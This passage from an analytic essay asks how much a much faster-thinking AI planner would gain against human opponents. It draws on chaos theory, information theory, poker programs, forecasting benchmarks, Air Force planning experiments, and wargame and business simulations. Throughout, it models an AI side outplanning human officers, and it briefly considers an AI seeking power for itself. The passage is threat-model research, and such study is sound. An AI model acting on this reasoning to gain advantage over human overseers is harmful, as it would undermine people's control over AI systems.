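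They also expect long-term skill to be hard to train. If every step of a plan has some chance of reaching a dead end, the share of attempts that get far enough to learn from falls exponentially with the plan's length. With a 5% chance per step, only about 0.6% of attempts would survive 100 steps. A company also can't go back ten years and try again, as AlphaZero could from an earlier position in a game.

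Their evidence about people comes from cognitive tests that the Swedish army gave recruits. Dal Bó and colleagues matched the scores to the men's later jobs. The table shows how far each group's average score was above the average for all the men tested.

| Occupation | Standard deviations above average |
|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 0.4 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 0.6 |
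| Mayors | 0.6 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 |
| Political scientists | 0.9 |
| Economists | 1.0 |
| Medical doctors | 1.2 |

Barak and Edelman class politicians and chief executives as long-term decision-makers. If processing information were the key to that work, they would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above average. But the chief executives of large companies were at roughly the 80th percentile, below the doctors, even though they earned three times as much. Barak and Edelman think it unlikely that companies would pay so much and still overlook cleverer candidates who could do the job better.

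The test scores are weak evidence for the conclusion. Among chief executives, the average rises with company size, from 0.4 to 0.85, although running a large company presumably involves more people and longer plans. The gap between the heads of large companies and lawyers is only 0.05. The classification is also debatable. A commenter on the essay pointed out that scientists follow long-term programmes too, such as Richard Hamilton's outline for proving the Poincaré conjecture, whose value was uncertain until Grigori Perelman turned it into a proof. Above all, the scores compare people who think at about the same speed, so they don't show how well a mayor would plan with a hundred times as long to think about each decision.

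AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), part of the same investigation as Heninger's pinball calculation, accepts some of Barak and Edelman's argument but disagrees with their diagram, which shows the skill needed for the best possible forecast falling back to a modest level once events become unpredictable. It says that the marginal benefit of more intelligence declines, rather than the skill needed, since finding the right rules of thumb for a chaotic situation and knowing how to use them can be very difficult. A small benefit would also explain the Swedish scores if companies and voters had to trade intelligence against something else, such as charisma. AI Impacts agrees that a superintelligence's advantage over people may be smaller than many expect, but sees no reason to think it is close to zero, because people are bad at many things that aren't inherently unpredictable.

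The comparison to weather also fits wealth and technology poorly. Weather keeps returning to the same range of conditions, so after two weeks a forecast is no more useful than a simple average. Wealth and technology have grown for centuries without levelling off, and a country that invested well in 1850 didn't drift back to the average by 1900. If the AI's side puts its resources into shipyards and the officers' side doesn't, the AI can be fairly confident that its side will have more ships in ten years, even if it can't predict the outcome of any battle.

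A defender of Barak and Edelman can answer that growth is predictable because it follows simple trends, which people can extend about as well as a machine can. That argument holds for a trend that everyone can see, but it is weaker for choosing between investments or inventing something that changes the trend. In those cases, more analysis may reveal an option that nobody else has noticed.

### Choosing plans that stay predictable

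A planner only has to predict the things its plan depends on. In Heninger's account of pinball, for example, professional players catch the ball with the flippers and aim it up a ramp that scores well and returns the ball to them. Neither professionals nor beginners can predict where a ball will go among the disks, but professionals play far better because they keep the ball away from the disks.

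Suppose the fleet has to land supplies in about three weeks, too far ahead for any useful forecast, on a coast where 30% of days are stormy. A plan that needs calm weather on one particular day has a 70% chance of success, and no amount of simulation will raise that chance. Without a better forecast, a plan that can use any one of three days would succeed 97% of the time if storms came independently, and somewhat less often in practice because bad weather tends to last.

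Speed helps the AI find such plans. It can test thousands of candidates against hundreds of possible storms, discard those that work in only a few, and look for cheap changes that make the rest more robust. A human staff might test a handful in the same time. But the search still depends on the model's accuracy. If the simulated storms are milder than real ones, the AI will choose a plan that is robust only in the simulation.

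Sometimes a planner can also make a system more predictable. Engineers can hold a double pendulum, a standard example of chaos, upright by vibrating its base rapidly. This works without forecasting or measuring the pendulum's motion, but only if they can shake the base. Weather is harder to control. According to AI Impacts, people can influence it somewhat, for example by seeding clouds, but they would have to adjust their efforts every day as the uncertainties grew.

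The general argument from unpredictability is much weaker because a planner may be able to avoid chaos. The same argument would imply that people can't carry out long plans either, yet they build canals and run space programmes that take decades. Chaos would protect humanity from a faster planner only if every route to a decisive advantage passed through something unpredictable. Another reader who commented on Barak and Edelman's essay similarly objected that an AI needs only one long-term plan that works.

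However, a plan that avoids every unpredictable step may be slow or expensive, or may not exist. Waiting for any of three calm days means keeping the supply ships longer near the coast, where the enemy can find them. If the only way to the coast is a narrow strait in the storm season, the AI has to gamble on the weather even after comparing every possible plan.

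## Missing information and unpredictable opponents

An AI can learn from weather records how often a strait is stormy in November, but it has no similar record of what the enemy has decided to do, because that decision may exist only in a few officers' heads. Extra thinking time helps the AI work out the decision only if it has already seen something that the decision affected.

### The data-processing inequality

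Information theory, the mathematics of signals that Claude Shannon founded in 1948, states this limit exactly. Let *W* be the fact the AI wants to know, *O* everything it has observed, and *P* anything it computes from *O*, such as a map or a plan. The mutual information *I*(*W*; *O*) measures, in bits, how much knowing *O* reduces uncertainty about *W*. If the AI learns about *W* only through *O*, then

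*I*(*W*; *P*) ≤ *I*(*W*; *O*)

This is the data-processing inequality. In words, no computation on an observation can add information about the world that the observation lacks.

Suppose the enemy's submarines are in one of four equally likely harbours, so the AI is missing two bits. A report places them on the north coast, which has two of the four harbours. That supplies one bit, and the AI can now name the right harbour half the time. Thinking about the report for another 83 hours won't improve those odds. If the AI remembers that one of the northern harbours is too shallow for submarines, it can work out the answer, but that knowledge was already part of *O*.

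The inequality doesn't measure how much of the information in *O* a thinker uses. Suppose the AI intercepts a coded message that reveals whether an attack will come from the east or the west. The enemy used one of 10,000 keys, only the right key produces readable text, and testing a key takes a minute of human work. The message contains the whole answer, but in fifty minutes a human staff could test only 50 keys, which would raise its chance of guarding the correct side from 50% to 50.25%. In the same time, an AI with *s* = 100 could test 5,000 keys and reach 75%. At *s* = 200, it could test them all and be certain.

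Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, proposed a measure that captures this difference. They take a family of predictors, *V*, and compare how well its best members predict *Y* with and without seeing the signal *X*:

*I*<sub>*V*</sub>(*X* → *Y*) = *H*<sub>*V*</sub>(*Y*) − *H*<sub>*V*</sub>(*Y* | *X*)

Each *H*<sub>*V*</sub> is the lowest average surprise that any predictor in the family *V* can achieve. If *V* contains every possible function, the measure equals Shannon's, as *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) explains. The theory doesn't model time, but a thinker with more time can do longer calculations and so has, in effect, a larger *V*. A signal can hold a lot of information but very little that a particular reader can use, as *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes of the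 internal signals of learning systems.

The data processing inequality is a theorem about Shannon information. Usable information is a different quantity, and processing can increase it, although for the limited models that people actually build it stays below the Shannon information. Two papers disagree about whether this increase breaks the inequality, but only because they word it differently. Xu and colleagues say that computation can create usable information "in violation of the data processing inequality", while *Data Checklist* (2024) says there is no violation, because processing only makes existing information easier to use.

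A faster thinker's advantage comes from extracting information that a slower thinker misses in the same observation. Sometimes there is nothing more to extract. If the enemy encrypts a message with a one-time pad, a random key that is as long as the message and used only once, the coded text is equally consistent with "east" and "west". Even an AI that tested every key could not tell from it which word was sent. A message can also make a prediction worse. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* notes that usable information can be negative in a single case, meaning that the predictor would have done better to ignore the input. An enemy who knows that the AI reads its messages might send one to mislead it.

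### A scout against more thinking

Suppose a commander expects an attack by one of two equally likely routes. Guarding the right route is worth 100 points and guarding the wrong one is worth nothing. With no evidence about the route, either choice is worth 50 points on average, whether the commander thinks for a minute or a year. A scout's report that is right 80% of the time raises the average to 80, a gain of 30 points, but the time it takes to arrive adds to the waiting time *w*.

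A second scout of the same quality doesn't improve the commander's odds. The commander follows the scouts if they agree and guesses if they disagree, so the chance of guarding the right route is still 0.64 + 0.32 × ½ = 80%. A third scout allows a majority vote, which raises the chance to 89.6%. More observation doesn't help steadily either.

Now suppose the commander already has a large archive of the enemy's past fuel orders, which points to the right route 70% of the time. The AI has time to read it, but a human staff does not. Without a scout, the AI's plan is worth 70 and the staff's is worth 50, so speed is worth 20 points. A scout raises both plans to 80, adding 30 points for the staff but only 10 for the AI, and speed is then worth nothing. When the scout's report and the archive point to different routes, the scout is more likely to be right, so the AI follows the scout every time,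 just as the staff does.

In this example, more thinking can make up for less scouting, and more scouting for less thinking. This supports Yudkowsky and Soares's view that a good thinker needs fewer experiments, but only where the answer is already in the existing data and nobody has had time to find it. It also suggests that a slow side can cancel some of a fast side's advantage by buying better sensors.

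### Opponents who choose at random

The two routes may be equally likely because the enemy tossed a coin. Game theorists use the term "mixed strategy" for a plan that leaves the choice to chance. Their simplest example is matching pennies, in which two players each show a coin. One wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they don't.

Suppose you win a round when your coin matches your opponent's. If your opponent shows heads half the time, at random, you win half the time on average whatever you do, because earlier tosses don't help you predict the next one. If your opponent shows heads 60% of the time and you know it, you can win 60% of the time by always showing heads. (Copying the opponent's mix of 60% heads and 40% tails would win only 52%.) But an opponent who notices that you always show heads will switch to tails and win every round.

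The AI also has to play enough rounds to discover the bias before it can use it. After five rounds against the player who chooses heads 60% of the time, there is a 68% chance that heads has come up more often than tails. After 25 rounds, the chance is 85%. Thinking faster doesn't make the rounds happen sooner, and a war may consist of only one round.

But people who try to choose at random tend to fall into patterns. In the 1950s, David Hagelbarger and Shannon, both at Bell Labs, each built a machine that won more than half its rounds against people by looking for such patterns. The machines were primitive, so it didn't take much computation to predict people's choices. The officers can protect themselves with even less effort by tossing a real coin.

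If the enemy picks one of two routes by coin toss, the AI still knows both routes and can prepare for them. Suppose it uses its 83 hours to find a way to place its ships that stops half the attack even if it guards the wrong route. It then scores 100 for guarding the right route and 50 for guarding the wrong one, so its average against a perfectly random enemy rises from 50 to 75, even though it can't predict the route any better than before.

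### Poker

Poker has hidden cards and opponents who try to be unpredictable, yet more thinking time helps a lot. Looking at a single bet explains part of the reason.

In the last betting round of a poker game, the pot holds 100 chips. The AI has either a winning hand or a losing one, with equal probability, and its opponent can't tell which. The AI can bet 100 more. The opponent can then fold, which gives up the pot, or call, which matches the bet and forces both players to show their cards. The AI always bets with a winning hand, but it must decide how often to bluff by betting with a losing one.

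| Bluffs with a losing hand | Opponent's best reply | AI's average result |
|---|---|---|
| Never | Always fold | 50 chips |
| Half the time | Folding and calling do equally well | 75 chips |
| Always | Always call | 50 chips |

Working out the right mix is worth 25 chips a hand and requires no information about the opponent's cards or character. A chess-style search fails here because it scores each position in isolation, while the value of a bluff depends on what the AI would have done with other hands.

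Libratus, a poker program by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University, dealt with hidden cards in stages. Before play, it computed a rough strategy for a simplified game that treated similar hands and similar bets as the same. It did this by playing against itself many times and shifting towards actions that would have worked better. In the later betting rounds of a real hand, it recomputed its strategy for the rest of the hand in much finer detail. This search covered every hand either player might hold, weighted by probability. It also had to ensure that the opponent couldn't do better against the new strategy than against the rough one, whatever cards the opponent held. If the opponent bet an unexpected amount, Libratus solved the rest of the hand again with that amount included. In 2017 it beat four leading professionals over 120,000 hands of two-player no-limit poker.

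In six-player poker, searching to the end of a hand takes too long. Brown and Sandholm's next program, Pluribus, stopped its search partway through the hand and assumed that each player could then continue in any of four styles, three of which leaned towards folding, calling and raising respectively. A plan that worked against only one style would score badly, so the search avoided it. Pluribus beat professionals in 2019.

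In a 2024 talk, Brown said that letting a poker program think for 20 seconds in a hand improved it as much as making the model 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer. He had made his models only about 100 times larger in the three years before that discovery, so the figure of 100,000 is presumably an extrapolation. It also favours thinking far more than Jones's result for Hex, where a hundred times more thinking had about the same effect as fifty times more training. One likely reason is that Brown compared some search with none, and the first seconds of search probably help most. His comparison doesn't show how much the program would improve if it thought for a hundred times longer than 20 seconds.

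A poker program can also list every possibility for the cards it can't see. Once all five shared cards are on the table, the opponent must hold one of 990 two-card hands, and Libratus could consider every one. But a naval planner can't list every weapon, alliance or deception that the enemy might have prepared, and a search can't assign a probability to something missing from its list.

### How far ahead people and AI can forecast events

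Forecasting tournaments test the harder case, where forecasters aren't given a list of rules or possibilities. They give probabilities for events such as elections, and the organisers score them once the outcome is known. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

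Forecasts get worse the further ahead they look, mostly because the relevant news hasn't happened yet. *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the news matters by replaying the first three months of 2026 to AI models whose training had ended earlier. The models answered 330 questions drawn from Al Jazeera articles. They weren't given a list of possible answers, so low scores don't mean they did worse than chance. The table shows how often the top answer from GPT-5.5, the best model, was right.

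| News available to GPT-5.5 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Only articles from before the three months began | 17.9% |
| New articles each day, with the model revising its earlier forecasts | 24.8% |
| Everything up to the day before each answer, one question at a time | 31.2% |

The model and its reasoning setting were the same in all three rows. Fresh news improved the score in the second row by seven points. The model in that row could also have read the late news, so the further gain in the third row has a different cause. Goel and colleagues attribute the difference to the model's failure to revise its forecasts efficiently. When they started several models from a weak model's forecasts, all of them stayed too close to those forecasts, even though the scores they received indicated that something was wrong.

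*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) compared language models' forecasts of 1,367 events with prices in prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes and the price serves as a probability. Accuracy improved as an event came closer, but market prices adjusted to late information faster than the models' forecasts did.

*The knowability of the future*, an analysis of about a million resolved market contracts, found that market prices were well calibrated over periods from hours to years, even early on, when information was scarce. Events priced at 70%, for example, happened about 70% of the time. This may sound more optimistic, but a forecaster can be well calibrated without being accurate. Someone who gives every coin toss a 50% chance of heads is perfectly calibrated and still can't predict a single toss. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across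 12 Domains* (2026) adds that the prices were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

Experts can be badly wrong about events several years away. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. In a tournament about long-term risks, superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in earlier tournaments) had given this a 2.3% chance and specialists 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

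### Whether more effort improves a forecast

More reasoning helps up to a point. When Goel and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 at five effort settings, accuracy rose up to the second-highest setting and did not improve at the highest. The model also made many more searches and other tool calls at high effort, so part of the gain may have come from reading more rather than thinking more.

How the model searched made a large difference. In the last condition in the table, GPT-5.5 could search repeatedly and choose each query based on what it had just found. When it had only the articles returned by a single query, it was about half as accurate. This is an example of usable information, because the archive contained the same facts in both cases but the model had to reason to find them.

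A good procedure can replace some reasoning effort. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on 90 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. When the model searched and reasoned freely, its forecasts were markedly worse at the lowest effort setting. A version that had to break each question into parts was more accurate at every setting, and its accuracy stayed comparatively stable between them. It also used far fewer searches at medium and high effort.

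None of these experiments gave a model a hundred times longer than usual, but there is a rough estimate of how fast AI forecasters already are. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) writes that a language model can do in half an hour the research and analysis that would take him a week, which is a speed ratio of 80 if he works 40 hours a week. He works with an AI forecasting company and wasn't offering a measurement. If the ratio is even roughly right, AIs with most of the fleet game's speed advantage are already competing with expert human forecasters, and the results of that competition show how much foresight the advantage has produced.

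### AI against expert forecasters in late 2026

The forecasting site Metaculus regularly sets a team of the best AI forecasting programs ("bots") against its professional forecasters, and so far the two teams have roughly tied. A score of zero means a tie. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the latest results.

| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
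| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap is far too small to distinguish from chance (*p* = 0.935). The best individual people still have an edge, since four of the ten professionals finished above every bot. Combining more bots didn't produce better forecasts. A team of all 274 scored −12.08 because the weaker bots' forecasts diluted those of the best.

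ForecastBench, a continuously updated benchmark, produced a similar result earlier. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters on questions from prediction markets. The institute's earlier post, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, had extrapolated that parity would come in November 2026.

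The human forecasts in this comparison are old. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* points out that the superforecasters answered once, in July 2024, and worked largely alone, although research shows that they do better in teams and when they can update their forecasts. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the result, but the institute accepts that its comparison grows less reliable with time and planned a new human round for autumn 2026. Good Judgment also cited the large lead of Metaculus's professionals, which has since almost disappeared.

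Its other objection is that the AI systems may be copying market prices, since ForecastBench shows every forecaster a recent price for market questions. In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous Dominus (2026) calculated that submitting this price unchanged would score 70.9 on the benchmark's index, which Epoch AI describes as running from 0 to 100, with 50 for an uninformed guess. ForecastBench's own baseline models score 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, so they would do better to copy it exactly. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price. Only two showed signs of beating it, Cassi's system at 76.6 and the superforecasters at 75.6, and neither result is statistically significant after correcting for the 527 tests.

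Some AI companies report doing much better with real money. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) describes meeting a founder who said their AI had turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months. Alexander believes the founder, but the result is hard to interpret without knowing how many others tried the same thing and lost. People can beat markets too. *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (Good Judgment, 2026) reports that the day before the US elections, superforecasters had a better average Brier score than Polymarket on 16 races (0.086 versus 0.101). The sample is small, and one race was still undecided, though the superforecasters led either way.

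### Whether human forecasters are near the ceiling

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't forecast meaningfully better than people who use AI tools. They argue that much of the forecasting error is irreducible because the events are partly random, and that people are already close to the limit of accuracy. If so, an AI could forecast only slightly better than they do, however much faster it thinks.

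The Brier score makes the idea precise. If an event's true probability is *p* and a forecaster says *q*, the expected score is

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)<sup>2</sup>

No forecaster can remove the first term, which is the error due to chance. For an event with a 95% chance, a perfect forecaster scores 0.0475 on average, and one who says 90% scores 0.05. It would take about 300 such questions to tell the two apart. The superforecasters on ForecastBench have only 57 resolved market questions, and half of all market questions there have prices within five points of 0% or 100%. A better forecaster can score nearly the same as a worse one, just as a better chess engine can draw with another strong engine.

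*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, lists their prediction about forecasting among those that events have refuted or soon will. Events may soon refute it, but the results up to December 2026 don't, because the bots have matched the professionals without beating them. Beating superforecasters from July 2024 wouldn't settle the matter either, since the prediction is about people with access to current AI tools.

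The claim that people are near the limit looks weaker than the prediction. If superforecasters do better in teams, then individual superforecasters aren't at the limit. In the long-term tournament, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the progress that AI made on four benchmarks, while the specialists gave 24.6%. The specialists may have been more optimistic about their own field, but a better forecast was evidently available at the time. GPT-5.5's 31.2% against 24.8% shows that the best AI forecasters have room to improve as well. The bots rose from −20 to about zero in a year, but two seasons near zero are too few to tell whether they are stopping at a limit they share with people or are still improving and will pass the human level.

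Even if AIs only ever matched people's accuracy, their speed would give them an advantage in planning, which requires comparing options. At de Neufville's rate, an AI could forecast the outcomes of 80 plans in the week that a person needs for one, and then pick the most promising. De Neufville expects this to matter more than the accuracy of any single forecast, since assembling human forecasters to study every alternative is usually too slow and expensive. The benchmarks don't test this use of forecasting, because their questions are about events that the forecaster can't affect. Goel and colleagues explain that grading anything else would require an accurate simulation of what would have happened otherwise. Unlike the voters in a Senate race, an enemy also has a reason to make the AI's forecasts wrong.

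## Evidence from wargames, military planning and business competition

Military planners have to predict what will happen and decide what to do about it, and nobody can write down all the rules of a war. In 2025, the US Air Force began comparing human and AI planners in a series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Software developers built planning tools in about two weeks. Battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight, then tried them in simulated combat.

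### The Air Force's planning experiments

According to ExecutiveGov, battle managers in the first experiment worked through one scenario with their usual tools and then a similar one with AI prototypes. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports the Air Force's claim that AI made planning seven times faster without increasing mistakes. Some of the gain may have come from practice, because the run with AI came second.

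The second experiment, in July 2025, involved choosing the best available weapon for each target. Human staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds. Breaking Defense calculates that the AI tools were 400 times faster per plan. For the fleet game, the relevant comparison is total time, because a larger staff could also write more plans. By that measure, the AI tools were 120 times faster. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, said they were only 16 times faster in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. Neither account explains the difference.

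The third experiment, in September, required complete courses of action covering routes, fuel, timing and risk. The Air Force counted a plan as workable if it was "viable and tactically valid".

| Experiment | Human planners | AI tools | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds | Similar error rates |
| September 2025 | About 19 minutes | Under 1 minute | 48% workable for people, 97% for the best tool |

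Accounts of the quality of the AI's plans in July differ somewhat. In an official account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, Henley writes that the software's quality was similar to people's, and that fixing one algorithm would have raised one tool's share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. A general who spoke to Breaking Defense stressed that some AI plans wouldn't have worked. The mistakes were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather.

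The September figures, which come from Henley in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, favor AI on both speed and quality, but they compare the best of several tools with typical people who were working outside their training. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026), Ohlund explains that both sides received about 20 pages of documents, and that the people, under deliberate time pressure, often forgot or misremembered what they had read. The company behind the best tool had cleaned up every spreadsheet and converted the written briefings into a form its software could use.

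The better plans therefore seem to have come more from perfect recall and careful preparation than from extra thought. The tools used their speed to answer sooner and offer more options, whereas the fleet AI uses it to think longer about each order. The Air Force hasn't reported what a tool could do with the full 19 minutes. The published results also don't include any test of the plans against an enemy, and a workable plan can still lose. Writing courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards a plan that a force can carry out.

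Having more options can make up for lower quality. If each human plan has a 48% chance of being workable and the chances are independent, three plans include at least one workable one 86% of the time. Ten plans with a 70% chance each almost certainly include one, but somebody has to pick it out. In July, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems, or about 300 per problem. At a minute each, reading the solutions to one problem would take about five hours, so in practice a commander would have to trust the software's ranking.

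The gain was much smaller when people worked through a longer process with the tools. In May 2026, the Air Force linked tools that identified objects, matched weapons to them and wrote courses of action. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* quotes a battle manager whose team used to need 50 minutes to an hour for one task and could now do five or six in that time, or about one every ten minutes. If the tools still answered in seconds, people accounted for most of those ten minutes, and even an infinitely fast AI would have saved little more time. This is one participant's estimate, and the Air Force was still analysing the data. A later DASH experiment used ambiguous problems and game theory, which would be closer to a contest between planners, but Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* gives no performance figures for it.

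### Changing only the amount of thinking

The best test would vary how long the same model thinks in an open-ended contest. Few experiments do this. Most tests of AI in wargames, negotiation and business compare different models, which also differ in training and size, so they can't isolate the effect of thinking time.

The experiments that vary reasoning effort mostly use games with fixed rules. In *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026), OpenAI's small model GPT-5 mini played noughts and crosses against a perfect opponent. It chose an optimal move 76% of the time at low effort, 89% at medium and 92% at high. Its output grew from about 350 tokens per move at low effort to 1,900 at high. The even smaller GPT-5 nano wrote more than 7,000 tokens per move at high effort and still chose a suboptimal move about one time in eight. A person can learn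 to play this game perfectly in an afternoon, so the result is rather like Vinge's example of a dog's mind that might never reach human insight however fast it ran.

*Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) ran the open model GPT-OSS-120B in a game tournament at medium and high effort. At high effort, the model examined more possible continuations and won more often. Only the effort setting changed, so the extra thinking caused the improvement, but the paper still describes the models' planning as shortsighted.

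When the game keeps running while the model thinks, the benefit mostly disappears, as it did in the real-time tests of web tasks and simple games. *LOLPlay* (2026) set models 36 tasks in League of Legends, a fast online battle game. GPT-6 Astra completed nine at low effort, nine at medium and six at high, while its response time more than doubled. Two other models also completed the most tasks at low effort. GPT-6 Astra reached slightly more of the tasks' intermediate goals at medium effort (40.3%) than at low effort (37.7%), but fewer at high effort (33.7%). Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

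### Diplomacy and nuclear crises

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players control the European powers of the early twentieth century. They negotiate in private and then submit their orders simultaneously, so success depends on forming alliances and guessing who will break them. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) tested each model in 20 games as France, with the same small model always playing the other six powers. The score combined years survived, territory held and a bonus for winning early.

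OpenAI's o3 did best, with Kimi K2 close behind. When the researchers banned negotiation, o3 led Kimi K2 by 3.1 points, which is unlikely to be chance (*p* = 0.021). With negotiation, the lead shrank to 0.65 points, which could easily be chance. Duffy and colleagues suspected that o3's good relations with other players made it less likely to take their territory. If so, negotiation, the open-ended part of the game, made o3's skill at moving armies less useful. Better instructions also improved results without a faster or larger model. One small model won three of ten games with the basic prompt and nine of ten with a prompt that told it to attack.

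Some older evidence of unusual foresight comes from Diplomacy. Meta's 2022 program Diplodocus played a version without negotiation. Zijlstra, an expert player, recalls in *AI Finds A Way* (2026) that the program once entered one of Austria's home territories early on, which players often see as an act of war, and still finished in an extremely strong position. Zijlstra also matched the program's performance for a long time in one tournament, so a good human player could keep up with it.

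Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 crisis games. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next action, announced an intention and then secretly chose what to do, at the same time as its opponent. In games against other models, Claude Sonnet 4 won all six without a deadline but only two of six with one. GPT-5.2 won none of its four games without a deadline and six of eight with one.

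The deadlines were part of the story and didn't limit how long the models could think, so the results provide no evidence about the effects of thinking time. They do show that the winner can depend so much on the scenario that a single wargame could have made either model look like the better strategist.

### Simulated companies

Business simulations run for longer than most wargames and give each model plenty of time to think. In *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), 16 models each ran a fictional software company for 500 days, three times, at the highest effort available. Each run started with $1 million, and the models couldn't directly see what customers wanted or were willing to pay. Research took days or weeks to produce results, and a competitor kept raising customers' expectations.

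Only three models finished any run with more money than they started with. Claude Fable 5 did best, with $12.6 million, but a simple set of rules that didn't use a language model made $15.8 million. GPT-5.6 Sol made $11.3 million in one run and went bankrupt around day 190 in the other two.

The comparison with the simple rules isn't entirely fair to the models. Chen and colleagues tried many settings for the rules in the simulator and reported the best, whereas each model had to learn about the market while running the company. But the comparison shows what a planner can gain from an accurate simulator, which a company in a real market doesn't have.

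When Chen and colleagues also ran Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol inside the commercial coding programs Claude Code and Codex, the models took far fewer turns per simulated day and earned less. This comes close to testing the same model with less deliberation, but the programs also give the model different instructions, which the researchers suspect caused the change. They also removed the competitor for one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which made the task much easier.

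*FM-Bench* (Wang, Gao et al., 2026) had 15 models manage a football club for 20 simulated years. The clock stopped at each of the 340 to 400 decisions, so the models had unlimited time to think. Their total output ranged from 28 million to 194 million tokens, but the models that wrote more didn't score higher. The winner, Claude Fable 5, was among the three models that wrote the fewest tokens.

The result shows that a rival with better judgement can beat a planner that thinks seven times as much. A weak model may write more because it is struggling, so this doesn't mean that thinking is useless.

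Some plans also failed because the model didn't follow them. Halfway through, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote in its notes that it should spend its idle cash on better players. It wrote much the same in year 19, but still finished with about 2.1 billion unspent. More planning time wouldn't have helped, because it already had the right plan.

### Data and judgement

Scholars of military strategy, including Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) and Hunter and Bowen (2024), object that machine planning lacks the data and judgement that strategy needs. Wars are rare and differ from one another, so a machine has few relevant examples to learn from. A commander also has to judge what an ambiguous enemy move means and how much a victory is worth. Thinking faster wouldn't fix poor data or a wrong aim.

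The newer results largely support the objection about data. The best DASH tool relied on people to prepare its information, and a battle manager told DefenseScoop that tools in the earlier experiment sometimes gave inaccurate results or failed to recognise a message. The football managers also learned little from experience about sellers' hidden price limits. They typically made 30 offers for each player they signed, while a program that knew those limits needed only one.

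Extra reasoning also seems to help less with gathering information than with using it. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) tested the small model GPT-OSS-20B on a task where it first collected evidence and then made a choice. High effort reduced losses from poor final choices by 10.9 percentage points but losses from poor evidence-gathering by only 3.0, even though the model used more tokens on the gathering. This result comes from only one small model, but a military planner with the same weakness would use its reports well and still send scouts to the wrong places.

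The evidence on judgement is more mixed. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with people in four simulated crises. The models made similar choices to people in the first round and then diverged. They mostly justified their choices by appealing to stability and cooperation, and reasoned little about an opponent who might want to harm them. By contrast, the models in Payne's study bluffed, predicted their rivals' moves and exploited apparent weakness. The procedures may explain much of the difference, since Payne required the models to predict the opponent's action before every move. If so, the models in the first study could think about an enemy but needed a reason to do so.

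An AI that can anticipate an enemy may still not know when to stop fighting. None of Payne's models chose to accommodate the opponent or withdraw, even under acute pressure, so a government would have good reason not to let them decide when to stop. However, this part of the objection is less reassuring about an AI that wants power for itself, because it could understand its opponents without sharing their view of which losses are acceptable.

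People face the same shortage of data. In the September experiment, fewer than half of the human plans were workable once the problems went beyond ordinary training. The objection is correct that machines can plan badly, but a machine only has to plan better than its opponent.

### When the other side has AI

So far, only one fleet has had an AI. Barak and Edelman think the relevant contest is one in which people have AI tools too, such as a company with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers competing with a company that AI runs entirely. If both sides in the fleet game had an AI with *s* = 100 and neither waited for human approval, the difference in thinking time would disappear, because the advantage comes only from the ratio between the two speeds.

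The football simulation shows that a lead can be harder to keep when opponents improve. In one version, each model played against 15 clubs run by fixed programs. In each of the four best runs, the model's club eventually won the title every year until the end. When Wang and colleagues put all 15 models in the same league, ten clubs won the title, and the champion kept it in only two of 19 seasons. Rivals bid for the leader's players, so an early lead no longer grew by itself. Claude Fable 5 still had the highest overall score, so better planning kept some of its value against opponents that adapted.

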